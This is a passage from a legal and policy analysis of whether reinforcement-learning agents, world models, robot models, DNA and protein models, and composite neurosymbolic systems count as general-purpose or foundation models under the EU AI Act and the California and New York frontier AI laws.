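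Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on technical grounds. They think most later training steps adjust a working model but leave in place the internal representation that lets it do many tasks. They would still classify a general-purpose model as general-purpose even after someone fine-tuned it to make one kind of prediction.

The law may not go quite that far. Neural networks can lose old skills while they learn new ones. If a company trained a language model to control one robot arm until it could do nothing else, the model would no longer meet the EU's requirement of competence in many tasks. Under the state laws, the model would still have been trained on broad data, but the company could argue that it had designed the finished model for a single job. Neither argument helps the developer of an ordinary chatbot or coding agent.

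Many of the broadest agents of 2026 are built on language models. Frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra now control robots directly and can generalize better than models built for robots, according to *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026). The researchers took small open models that already understood pictures and text and taught them to move a robot, using simple simulated tasks and the models' own successes. The robots then handled real tasks the models had not been trained on, such as passing an object between two arms in mid-air and finding a checkmate in one move.

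An experiment in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) helps explain why developers start with a model that already has some ability at the tasks. The original model succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts at LIBERO-Long, a group of simulated robot tasks. Reinforcement learning could hardly have taught it those tasks directly, because a model that almost never succeeds receives almost no reward to learn from. The researchers instead trained it on three other groups of tasks. It then succeeded in 39.0% of attempts at LIBERO-Long without training on it, and in 53.2% after they added LIBERO-Long to the training.

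An agent trained from scratch has this problem with nearly every difficult task, so its developer has to supply easier tasks that lead up to the hard ones. That is a practical reason to expect many general agents to begin as language models, and so to raise no new question about whether the definitions cover them.

### Research on agents that learn from experience

Some researchers want to do without that starting point, or at least to rely on it much less. Silver and Sutton argue that human-written data is running out as a source of progress. They expect agents that learn from experience to:

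- learn over months or years instead of in short conversations;
- act through software, sensors and instruments as well as dialogue;
- earn rewards from measured results, such as exam scores or the strength of a new material, instead of a person's opinion of an answer;
- plan by predicting what their own actions will cause.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives the example of AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more. The essay does not call for agents without language. Several of its hypothetical agents, such as a health assistant and a language tutor, would talk to their users and so could meet the Commission's test for general-purpose AI models.

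Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has a stricter aim. Its agent is meant to discover all knowledge through its own experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation", according to Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Huang and Lin are partners at Sequoia, which invested in the company, so their account is partly promotional. But the company has the money to try, since it raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Three of the six people it later hired as cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the system that beat leading players at StarCraft II. Ineffable has also arranged to use Google Cloud's Vera Rubin chips, according to Adshead (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*.

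Richard Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). His new company is Oak Lab. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his cofounder argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent must keep correcting what it has learned. They aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters.

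An agent like that might never reach the compute thresholds. If it adjusted all of its trillion parameters ten times a second, it would take about 50 years to use 10^23 FLOP and about 50,000 years to use 10^26. Unless its developer pooled the learning of many copies, the state laws would then not apply to it, whatever a court decided about its data. The EU could still treat it as a general-purpose AI model because of its abilities.

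Published agents are much less general than these plans. DeepMind researchers built a series of agents in XLand, a simulator that automatically generates three-dimensional worlds and games. A later agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), practiced on a huge variety of tasks so that it could learn new ones quickly. Its memory let it use what happened in earlier attempts at a task. But all of its tasks took place inside XLand.

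Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained single agents on ten groups of tasks, including walking, handling objects and simple games. Their method matched or beat a competing method that plans with a world model, and adapted better to unseen tasks. Training took 10 million steps, or up to 50 million in longer runs, compared with 20 trillion for the simulated agent in the earlier calculation.

These agents also depend partly on language and pre-training. They receive each task as a list of numbers that encodes a written instruction, and the versions that work from camera images use a vision network that other researchers had already trained.

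Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that agents did better if they also learned to predict what would happen next, including the next state of the environment. In a side test on two simulated bodies, making a network larger helped little or not at all when it learned from rewards alone. Such prediction is a form of self-supervised learning, so if developers of large agents adopt this method, a regulator could argue that the shortcut in recital 98 applies to those agents. A company could then describe its product as a pure reinforcement-learning agent even though it was trained partly by self-supervision.

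In *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing*, Zighem and Vie (2026) argue that nobody has yet built a foundation model for reinforcement learning, because each existing agent fits one family of environments. Their own prototype learned from randomly generated decision problems with at most a few dozen situations and four possible actions. It typically solved an unfamiliar five-by-five grid puzzle after 6 attempts, while a standard method needed 1,205. A developer could cite the paper as evidence that today's agents are not foundation models, but it would be weaker evidence about future agents. Zighem and Vie also use "foundation model" in the Stanford sense, which differs from the statutory one.

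### Whether experience is a "data set"

The simulated agent's developer could first argue from the ordinary meaning of "data set". People normally collect a data set before training a model on it, whereas an agent's experience doesn't exist until training begins and depends on the agent's actions. Researchers sometimes make the same distinction. Zighem and Vie use the word "dataset" for a fixed record of random actions that they gave their model to learn from, but not for what the model gathered by exploring. The developer could also point out that the European Parliament's earlier wording was only "broad data", so the word "set" should presumably add something to the meaning.

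The state could reply that dictionaries generally define a data set as a collection of related data, regardless of its source or when it was collected. Silver and Sutton themselves define experience as "data that is generated by the agent interacting with its environment". Many agents also store that data. In the work of Obando-Ceron and colleagues, a "replay buffer" records what the agent saw and did at each step, what reward it received and what happened next. The agent then learns from batches of these records. Simulated events can also make up a dataset, at least in technical usage. *MolmoB0T* (2026), for example, describes 1.7 million simulated robot demonstrations as a dataset.

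If the developer of the simulated agent sold the agent's records to a second company, and that company trained another agent on them, the second agent would clearly have learned from a data set. The first agent learned from the same records, so it would be strange to say that it had not learned from a data set.

This argument is weaker for an agent that learns from each moment once and keeps no record, because there is never a collection that anyone could copy or inspect. Sutton's view that learning is "not a special phase" (in the interview with Sequoia Capital) fits such an agent. A court could still treat the whole sequence of experience as a set, but that would stretch the ordinary meaning of "set".

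The tasks might count as a data set even if the agent's experience doesn't. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes an agent whose training tasks were drawn from a large pool generated in advance. A stored list of tasks is a data set in the ordinary sense, and one could say that the agent trained on it. Zighem and Vie instead generated new problems for every batch. If stored tasks count as a data set, two nearly identical agents could have different legal status because only one team saved its tasks in a file.

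The purpose of the acts favors counting an agent's experience as a "data set" whether or not the developer stores it. If only stored experience counted, a company could escape the law by deleting its records during training, without making the agent any less dangerous. This argument is stronger in California, where the act instructs courts to construe it liberally. The developer's best answer is that legislators wanted to cover a small class of models and wrote three conditions to define it. A court that accepted any source of learning as a "data set" would come close to removing one of those conditions.

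Both sides could also cite the acts' mention of reinforcement learning. The rule for counting compute lists it among the later changes a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". The state could argue that the legislators clearly regarded reinforcement learning as a kind of training, and that an agent can therefore train on the experience it produces. The developer could answer that the clause describes reinforcement learning applied to an existing foundation model, which suggests that a model becomes a foundation model in some other way.

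The clause is unlikely to help either side much, because it only concerns how to add up compute. It supports the view that an agent can be "trained" through rewards, but it doesn't settle what "data set" means. A court would probably accept stored experience as a data set. It is much harder to predict how a court would treat an agent that keeps no records.

### Whether the experience is broad

An agent can generate a large amount of data about a narrow subject, as a chess program does when it plays itself a billion times. The simulated agent, however, has practiced handling chemicals, using software and routing forklifts across thousands of environments, so its training data fits the California committee's description, "a wide range of knowledge and skills", fairly well.

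The agent's developer could object that the environments all came from one simulator, with the same physics and a limited set of objects, so that even a thousand warehouses are only variations of a single setting. That would be a good objection if the agent were trained only on such variations, but it is less convincing if the environments require different skills.

A court or regulator would therefore do better to look at the range of environments than at the number of steps. This approach also suits the state laws, under which a company can become a frontier developer as soon as it starts training. At that point, the company knows which environments it has built but can't yet know everything its agent will experience.

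### Whether actions are outputs

A company might argue that a movement is not an output, but the acts' definition of an AI model makes this difficult. The list of dangers in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes it harder still, because it shows that legislators were thinking of models that do things as well as models that answer questions. The act covers a model that does something that would be assault or theft if a person did it, and it treats loss of control that causes injury as a reportable incident.

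The company could point to an exception in the same act that covers "information that a frontier model outputs" if that information is already public. Here "outputs" has the narrower sense of giving information. But an exception for one kind of output doesn't imply that there are no other kinds.

Developers have more room to dispute what they designed an agent to do. Silver and Sutton mention the theory that an agent pursuing even a single reward in a complex world might become broadly capable, because it would have to master many skills to do so. A company that trained an agent only to maximize a factory's profit could say that it had designed the agent for profit and not for general output. That argument would fail for a company that chose a single reward because it hoped to produce general intelligence.

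Silver and Sutton also propose rewards that change with the user's goal, so that the same agent could help one person get fit and another learn Spanish. A developer that adopted this approach could hardly deny that it wanted general output. Ineffable would also have trouble denying it, because an attorney general could quote in court Huang and Lin's description of its planned agent as learning everything "from elementary motor skills to profound intellectual breakthroughs".

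### Games and physical tasks under the EU definition

The EU definition depends on what the agent can do, so these arguments about data and design do not affect it. The difficulty in applying it is deciding when tasks are "distinct".

Researchers often count small variations as separate tasks. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), which introduced XLand, a task is a combination of a game, a world and any other players, so changing the layout of the world creates a new task. An agent could master millions of these tasks and still only be able to move around simulated rooms and handle simple objects, so a company or regulator can't simply copy task counts into a legal assessment.

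The European Commission treats "playing chess or video games" as a narrow set of tasks, and the plural "games" suggests that a model does not become general just by playing several of them. Strategy, racing and negotiation games call for very different skills, so an agent that could learn any unfamiliar game in ten minutes would be general in the ordinary sense of the word. If it could only play games, however, it would probably still fail to meet the definition's requirements for range of tasks and integration into other products.

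The result could change if the agent played by looking at a screen and using a keyboard and mouse, because the same skills might let it operate a spreadsheet or a hospital's booking system. The AI Office would learn more by testing it on such software than by counting the games it can play.

Physical work raises the same problem. Picking up a thousand different objects is closer to one task with variations than to a thousand tasks, just as the Commission treats transcription as one narrow task even though speech can be about anything. Packing parcels, preparing blood samples and repairing a pump are more clearly distinct, because they have different goals and someone good at one may be bad at another. The agents of Obando-Ceron and colleagues have some of this variety, but they control simplified bodies in simulators, and it is doubtful that they perform any useful job "competently".

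The simulated agent would have a much stronger case for being general-purpose. The Commission accepts that image generators may be general-purpose, and an agent that can run a laboratory, learn new software and manage a warehouse has at least as strong a claim. Its developer might still argue that a few dozen physical and office jobs are a narrow range compared with what a language model can do.

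## World models, robot models and biological models

The simulated agent described earlier is imaginary, but large models of video, robot movement and DNA already exist. Most learned by self-supervision, which the EU definition mentions, and many are large enough to fit recital 98, but many produce no language. The recital suggests that they are general-purpose AI models and the Commission's rule of thumb suggests that they are not, so they are the best existing test of the definitions.

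The compute figures in the table are partly estimates from the formula given earlier for language models.

| Model | Parameters | Main training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (Meta) | 1.2 billion | Over a million hours of internet video | Probably below 10^23 | Numbers that summarize what happens in a video |
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | 2 trillion tokens of text for its base model, then about 970,000 robot demonstrations | Close to 10^23 | Movements of a robot arm |
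| Evo 2 (Arc Institute) | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion DNA bases | About 2.2 × 10^24 | DNA sequences |
| ESM3, largest version (EvolutionaryScale) | 98 billion | 771 billion tokens of protein data | About 10^24 | Protein sequences, structures and functions |
| ESM3, open version | 1.4 billion | Protein data | About 6 × 10^21, if it used the same number of tokens | The same |

All five models fit recital 98, at least on a literal reading. None is close to the state threshold of 10^26 operations. Even Evo 2 used only about 2.2% of that, so the state test matters for larger successors to these models.

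### Weather models and other physical systems

In its guidelines, the European Commission has already classified one kind of model that fits the recital, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP "specifically for modelling weather patterns or physical systems". The Commission excludes it for the same reasons as the chess-playing model. It fails the rule of thumb, and it is narrow if it can do nothing else competently.

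Weather models are becoming less narrow. Microsoft's Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters and forecasts air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical cyclones as well as the weather. Meteorologists have traditionally used separate systems for these tasks, so Microsoft could not rely on the Commission's example alone. But all of the tasks involve predicting how conditions will change across a map, and the Commission would probably still consider them a narrow range. The state test would probably give the same result, because data about the atmosphere and oceans hardly cover "a wide range of knowledge and skills".

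The phrase "physical systems" could include much more than the weather, such as a protein or a kitchen where a robot is clearing the table. But the example covers only models that are trained "specifically" for such modeling and have narrow abilities. It fits a model of one wind turbine better than a model trained on a million hours of video of people cooking, driving and playing sports.

### World models that do not generate video

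V-JEPA 2 learned from videos with parts hidden. It predicted a representation of the hidden parts, a list of numbers that captures what matters about the scene, rather than the missing pixels themselves. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls models of this kind world models "without generation", and *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) contrasts V-JEPA 2 with video generators for the same reason.

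*From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, gives the size and data in the table. To reach 10^23 FLOP, V-JEPA 2 would have had to process about 14 trillion patches of video, or nearly 4,000 for every second of its million hours of video. Developers usually sample only a few frames per second, so it probably used less compute than that. Even with more compute, it would not meet the rule of thumb, because it outputs a list of numbers rather than language or video.

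V-JEPA 2's abilities could still make it general-purpose. Another survey, *World Models* (2026), reports that it identified the motion in 77.3% of clips on one benchmark. On a harder benchmark, which required anticipating what a person in a kitchen would do next, it scored 39.7% for including the right action among five guesses. Researchers have also used it to control robots and to help a language model answer questions about videos.

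However, V-JEPA 2 does little of this alone. To classify actions, researchers train a small extra network that reads its representations. To answer questions, they connect it to a language model, which supplies the words and much of the knowledge. A regulator would have to decide which of these abilities belong to V-JEPA 2. It could reasonably count tasks that need only a small add-on, but not those that depend on a second large model. On that basis, V-JEPA 2 probably doesn't perform a wide enough range of tasks to meet the EU definition, despite recital 98.

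A larger model of this kind would have a better chance of meeting the state definition, which requires a model to be adaptable but does not require it to be competent already. Internet video is also a broad data set by most standards. The requirement that the model be "designed for generality of output" would be harder to meet. The developer could argue that the model always produces the same kind of numerical summary, while the state could reply that the summaries are useful because they describe almost any scene. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) lists a successor, V-JEPA 2.1, which is meant to produce more detailed representations, but that would not settle the argument.

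### World models that generate video

A world model that generates video from a written description meets the output condition in the Commission's rule of thumb, whatever its developer calls it. The compute condition is not very hard to meet either. According to the title of its paper, Open-Sora 2.0 is a "commercial-level video generation model" trained for $200,000. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, that would buy about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

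Many world models generate video from something other than text. The driving model described at the start, for example, uses a camera view and steering input, so it fails the test on the ordinary meaning of "text-to-video". It could pass if the developer let users add a prompt such as "heavy rain at night", even though it would be no better at simulating driving. The Commission might apply the test more loosely, as it did with its two examples of image-repair models.

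A company whose model passed the test but could produce only road scenes could still argue that the model is too narrow to be general-purpose, like the music model in the Commission's example. That argument would not help the developer of a model that can produce video of almost anything.

The rule of thumb also does not depend on how accurately a model represents the world. *From Generation to Simulation* distinguishes generating convincing video from simulating reality. A text-to-video model would meet the rule even if dropped glasses bounced in its videos. V-JEPA 2 would not meet it, although it can help a real robot pick up a glass.

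### Robot models with and without language

Meta's researchers turned V-JEPA 2 into a robot model, V-JEPA 2-AC, with only 62 hours of unlabeled recordings of robots, according to *V-JEPA 2* (2025). The model does not require language to receive a goal or to plan how to reach it. The user gives it a goal, such as a picture of a cup on a shelf. The model then predicts the representation that each of many possible sequences of movements would lead to, and chooses the sequence whose predicted representation is closest to that of the goal.

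V-JEPA 2-AC can grasp and move objects in rooms that were not in its training data, but someone must supply intermediate goals. Grasping and moving objects is one family of tasks, so the model falls outside the EU definition. It also fits the state definition poorly because its developer gave it a specific purpose.

OpenVLA, released in 2024, controls a robot arm using a camera image and a written instruction. Its developers started with Llama 2, a language model, and reassigned 256 rarely used tokens in its vocabulary to stand for movements. The model still produces a string of tokens, as a chatbot does, but the robot's software converts them into motion.

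It would be a stretch to call those tokens text. However, the guidelines' test is whether a model "can" generate language, and a model built this way might still be able to write if prompted. But robot training can destroy that ability, so a regulator would have to test the finished model. It is also uncertain whether OpenVLA meets the other half of the rule of thumb, because its compute is so close to the 10^23 FLOP threshold. Under the state definitions, a larger model of the same kind would meet the condition on broad data because it was trained on text, but its developer could say that it designed the model only to move robot arms.

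Other robot models start from video generators. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) estimates training costs for one built on Wan, a large video model. The robot model's visual part has 4.9 billion parameters and processes 294 tokens per training example when it learns by generating future frames. By the usual formula, each example takes about 8.6 × 10^12 FLOP. If the original video model took 10^23 FLOP to train, a robot company would need nearly four billion examples to exceed a third of that, the point at which it would generally become the provider of a modified model. The duties for the model would therefore normally stay with the company that made the video generator.

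Burden and colleagues expected their test of generality to remain relevant for about two years, and noted that advances in robotics could change which kinds of input and output matter. A robot model with much wider abilities than these would weaken the case for leaving physical skills out of the score.

### Whether DNA and protein models generate language

Evo 2 is a model trained to predict DNA sequences from organisms across all domains of life. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that, without special training, it can estimate whether mutations are harmful, including mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. It can also generate new DNA, up to the length of a small bacterial genome or a yeast chromosome.

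ESM3 works with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function. A user supplies the known parts, and the model fills in the rest. For example, a researcher might specify a function and part of a structure and ask for a protein that has both.

The largest ESM3 and Evo 2 models used well over 10^23 FLOP, so whether they meet the Commission's rule of thumb depends on what counts as "language". Hopkins (2025) argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* that protein and DNA sequences could qualify, because combinations of amino acids carry meaning much as words do and the guidelines don't limit the term to human language. Scientists often describe biology in terms of language. Brixi and colleagues call Evo 2 a language model. *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Commission's own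 science service, describes each level of biology as having a vocabulary and a grammar.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, want the Act to cover ESM3 but conclude that the guidelines exclude it. They point out that the Commission's reasons for singling out language, such as its use for communication, describe human language. That is the more natural reading of "language" in the guidelines. A DNA sequence stores information, but nobody can use one to explain a plan or ask a question. Brixi and colleagues did write short Morse code messages into the patterns of DNA they designed with Evo 2, but they chose the messages themselves.

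The case for covering ESM3 is slightly stronger, because the model accepts keywords for a protein's function and can fill in missing information about function. If it produces those keywords, it arguably generates a little human language. This argument isn't absurd, since the Commission was willing to count a sound-effects model's incoherent speech as language, but a list of technical labels would be a weak basis for regulating a protein model.

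Even a generous reading of "language" would not cover every version of ESM3. The smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters, was probably trained with about one-fifteenth of the compute in the Commission's threshold, yet it is the version anyone can download and the one Qureshi and colleagues focus on. They attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to it, but Hopkins gives about that figure for the largest version, and the formula supports Hopkins.

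### Whether biology is general enough

If these models fail the rule of thumb, the Commission can still consider their abilities. Hopkins argues that ESM3 has the abilities the Commission associates with generality, because it stores knowledge about proteins and reasons across their sequence, structure and function. Qureshi and colleagues list tasks such as predicting a protein's structure, finding a sequence that will fold into a given structure, and identifying what a protein does. They think it is unclear whether tasks within one field of science can make a model general.

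Hopkins also suggests that a narrow biological model could qualify because other models can use its output. For example, one model could design a viral genome and another could predict how dangerous the virus would be. This is a good reason to worry about combinations of models, but a model meets the definition in Article 3(63) only if it can perform many tasks itself.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts ESM3 and Evo 2 in a "general-purpose" category of its biological AI database, alongside frontier language models. But the category distinguishes them from tools that do a single biological task, which is a lower standard than the Act's.

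There is also evidence that biological models are less competent than their range of tasks suggests. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organization, found that biological foundation models still perform poorly on cases unlike their training data and that purpose-built tools outperform them on specific tasks. Evo 2's developers deliberately left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, and its predictions about proteins from human viruses were no better than chance. However, a model doesn't have to be the best at any task to be competent, and it can have a gap in one area and still be general.

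Evo 2 arguably meets the definition in Article 3(63), and the argument is stronger than for a weather model. It handles many organisms, and its tasks include ones as different as diagnosing harmful mutations and designing genomes. Recital 98 also supports including it, and carries more authority than the Commission's guidelines. However, all of its tasks concern biological sequences, and the Commission would have to make an exception to its own rule of thumb to include it.

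Hopkins also cites Annex XIII of the Act, as do Qureshi and colleagues. The annex lists criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk. One criterion is the model's types of input and output, and the annex gives biological sequences as an example. The example shows that legislators had biology in mind, but the annex applies only to models that are already general-purpose, so it could refer to a language model that also reads DNA.

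A successor to Evo 2 trained with more than 10^26 operations would have more difficulty meeting the state definitions. Brixi and colleagues emphasize "generalist capabilities over task-specific optimization", which an attorney general could quote as proof that the developer designed the model for generality. Scientists can also adapt it easily, for instance by training a small classifier on its representations. The requirement of a broad data set would be the hardest to meet. DNA from every domain of life is broad for biological data, but a court that required a range of subjects would probably still find it too specialized.

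### The dispute over biological hazards

The main argument for excluding these models from the definitions is that they are specialized, and its clearest official statement is in the Commission's guidelines. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, also describes biological tools as "narrow but highly capable". But it calls for governments to act against misuse, so it does not treat narrowness as a reason to leave a tool unregulated.

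Hopkins argues that biological models are dangerous enough to justify covering them. A chatbot might help more people attempt a biological attack, but a biological model could make an attack much worse, for example by predicting how to make the 1918 influenza virus more transmissible. Qureshi and colleagues divide an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective and were not tested by experiment.

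Peppin and colleagues (2025) are more skeptical in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. Qureshi and colleagues summarize the paper as arguing that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* gives one reason for doubt, that novices are unlikely to use the tools successfully, but adds that a general-purpose assistant could remove that barrier by choosing a tool, running it and explaining the results.

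This possibility makes the EU's current division of duties look odd. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate biological risks. The company behind an assistant that operates Evo 2 could therefore have to assess those risks, while the developer of Evo 2 would not.

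Extending the duties to biological models would also create a practical problem, because developers may have no proper way to carry out the required evaluations. Ruiz Serra and colleagues surveyed 480 of these models and concluded that the AI Act assumes evaluation methods that do not yet exist. They recommend developing these methods rather than exempting the models.

A model's danger, however serious, is not evidence that the model is general. A system that could only design dangerous viruses would be about as narrow as a chess program. To cover such a system, legislators need a rule that does not depend on generality, and the United States briefly had one.

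### The American threshold for biological data

In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the government on powerful AI models. Besides its general definition, the order contained a technical test that would apply until the Department of Commerce wrote its own conditions. The test covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained "using primarily biological sequence data". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the test as a simple set of objective criteria that laboratories could check for themselves.

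The American test for biological models depended on their training data rather than on generality or language. Evo 2 would have exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of about 22, and the largest ESM3 by a factor of about 10. The small open version of ESM3 would have been below it. The Commission later chose the same number, 10^23, for its rule of thumb, but added a language condition that excludes the biological models the American threshold was meant to cover.

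The word "primarily" would have caused disputes. If a company trained a model on 45% protein sequences and 55% web text, the higher threshold would presumably have applied, even though the model might have learned as much biology as a specialized one. The test also did not specify whether to measure the share by tokens, compute or something else. Nor was it clear whether the protein structures and functions used to train ESM3 would have counted, since they are biological data but not sequences.

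President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the Arc Institute released Evo 2. No American frontier law has restored the lower threshold. The latest federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts help with biological weapons as a catastrophic risk only when it comes from a frontier model. A DNA model trained with ten times the compute of Evo 2 would still be below the threshold, so the bill would not cover it, however dangerous it was.

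Hopkins asked the EU's AI Office in November 2025 to publish guidance that would clearly include biological models. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's guidelines up to July 2026 and includes no such document. The Commission has also proposed a European Biotech Act. According to Ruiz Serra and colleagues, its AI provisions include guidance on using AI in the development and later life of medicines. That guidance would help a company that uses Evo 2 to find a drug, but it would not place duties on Evo 2's developer.

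## Neurosymbolic and other composite systems

Evo 2 and V-JEPA 2 are each a single trained network, so a regulator at least knows what to test for generality. Many AI products combine several networks with ordinary software, and sometimes only the combination is general. The frontier AI laws regulate models, and EU law distinguishes a model from the larger system that contains it. A general language model that calls a proof checker therefore remains a general-purpose AI model, but a system that can do many tasks may contain no such model if it is assembled from narrow networks.

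### Why the laws distinguish models from systems

Duties on model developers make sense because one model can end up in thousands of products, and its developer can fix a problem once for all of them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a model that repeats sensitive training data. The model's developer can prevent this more reliably than the companies that build agents on it.

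Other problems come from the parts of the system around the model, such as instructions and filters. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had used another company's language model and blamed its abilities for the material, but the court looked at how they had changthe model's instructions and configured its safety limits.

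### A framework for drawing the boundary

The AlienChat case comes from *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, in which Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) tried to define the boundary between a model and a system. They screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and read more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organizations. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a similar term, but only 43 of an AI model.

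Most of the official definitions come from the OECD, which drew on a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the textbook, a model is an agent's knowledge of how the world works, which it consults before acting. The OECD first used "model" in a similar sense, but by 2024 it also applied the word to any function that turns inputs into outputs. Its 2024 text expressly includes the part of a reinforcement-learning agent that chooses actions, even if the agent never predicts what will happen next. This supports treating the simulated agent's network as an AI model, although the OECD's text does not bind EU courts.

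Sun and colleagues propose two definitions of an AI model. The broad one covers any computational construct that draws inferences and forms the "reasoning or knowledge core" of a system. The practical one, for today's neural networks, covers only the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. Small trained add-ons that adjust a network's parameters are therefore part of the model, while written instructions and a database of documents are not. The status of filters is less clear, because Sun and colleagues count some trained filters as part of the model in one passage but treat output filters as part of the system in another.

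Several trained parts count as one model if they work together to produce a single inference and cannot do so separately. This covers "mixture of experts" models, in which a trained router sends each piece of input to a few of many sub-networks.

Sun and colleagues do not apply their practical definition to symbolic or neurosymbolic AI, and they acknowledge that it may not suit models built without training. They also leave open whether an agent's tools are part of its system and when a change to a model creates a new one. If a law needs to cover a system with no identifiable model, they think legislators should add an explicit provision instead of broadening the meaning of "model".

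The table gives the likely classification of four designs, assuming that each performs a wide range of tasks and exceeds the relevant compute threshold.

| Design | EU: general-purpose AI model? | California and New York: foundation model? |
|---|---|---|
| General language model that calls a proof checker | Yes, because the language model qualifies by itself | Yes, for the same reason |
| Narrow networks joined by hand-written logic | Probably not, because no single network is general | Uncertain, because the whole may count as one model |
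| System that learns programs or rules | Possibly, because the definition does not require a neural network | Uncertain, because the search for programs may not count as training |
| Rules written entirely by people | Doubtful, and impossible if the software only carries out fixed instructions | No, because nobody trained it on data |

### A language model that calls a proof checker

Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, AlphaProof, combines a trained network with a proof checker. The network proposes steps in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and the Lean software accepts a step only if it follows logically from what came before. If Lean rejects a step, the network can try another. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry reached the silver-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

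If a general language model proposes the steps, the EU's rules for models apply to it as they would without Lean. People wrote the checker, and it has no trained parameters, so under Sun and colleagues' definition it is part of the system rather than the model.

The checker can still affect what the model's developer has to do. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers of models with systemic risk should test them together with tools, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. So if a language model plans more reliably with a solver, its developer should test it with the solver. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* adds that tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk.

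A network that could write only proofs, however, would not be general-purpose. Lean proofs are code, which the Commission counts as text, so with enough compute the network would meet the Commission's rule of thumb, but like the transcription model, it would be too narrow. The classification therefore depends on the network that calls the checker, not on whether the system is neurosymbolic.

### Generality that appears only in the whole

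Suppose a company wants to match the simulated agent without training one general network, so it trains twelve narrow ones. These include networks that recognize objects, plan routes, control a gripper, and read laboratory instruments. A hand-written program decides which network to use at each moment. The combined system can run a laboratory and manage a warehouse, but none of the networks can do much alone.

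Article 3(63) requires the AI model itself to be general, so the classification depends on whether the company has one model or twelve. Under Sun and colleagues' test, it probably has twelve, because the object recognizer can still recognize objects without the others. The company would have one model if it had trained the networks together and they exchanged signals that no other software could use.

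Definitions that apply to individual models give developers an incentive to build systems in separate pieces. A mixture-of-experts model with a trained router counts as one model. If a developer trained twelve experts separately and replaced the router with hand-written rules, it could argue that it had twelve narrow models, even if customers noticed no difference. The design might perform worse, which would limit its appeal.

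The European Commission's guidelines give regulators some room to resist that argument. The Commission interprets "model" in "a broad sense" because merging, compression and other techniques make it hard to tell where one model ends. However, it adopted this interpretation to treat successive versions of a model as one model, not to treat separate networks that work side by side as one.

The rule on merged parameters is similarly limited and does not apply to networks that only pass results to one another. Suppose each of the twelve networks took 10^24 FLOP to train. If the company averaged or merged their parameters into one network, the total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed the threshold for systemic risk. Because the networks remain separate, each stays at a tenth of the threshold.

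Burden and colleagues offer a possible way to count a system's components together when assessing generality. They point out that tools can greatly extend a model's abilities, and that a model's generality can depend on the systems it could be part of. For example, a calculator can make up for weak arithmetic, and web search can supply information the model lacks. They leave policy-makers to choose which components a model may use during an assessment.

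That choice could decide the outcome for the twelve networks. If the object recognizer could use the other eleven as tools, it would appear able to run a laboratory, although it would contribute only a small part of the work. A more sensible rule would credit a model with what it achieves with a tool when the model itself decides how to use the tool. A language model that translates a scheduling problem into equations and sends them to a solver would get credit, but the object recognizer would not, because the hand-written program decides how to use the other networks.

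If the company also added a general language model so that customers could talk to the system, the EU's duties for models would apply to that model's provider. Those duties would still not apply to the twelve networks, even though the networks move the forklifts and handle the chemicals.

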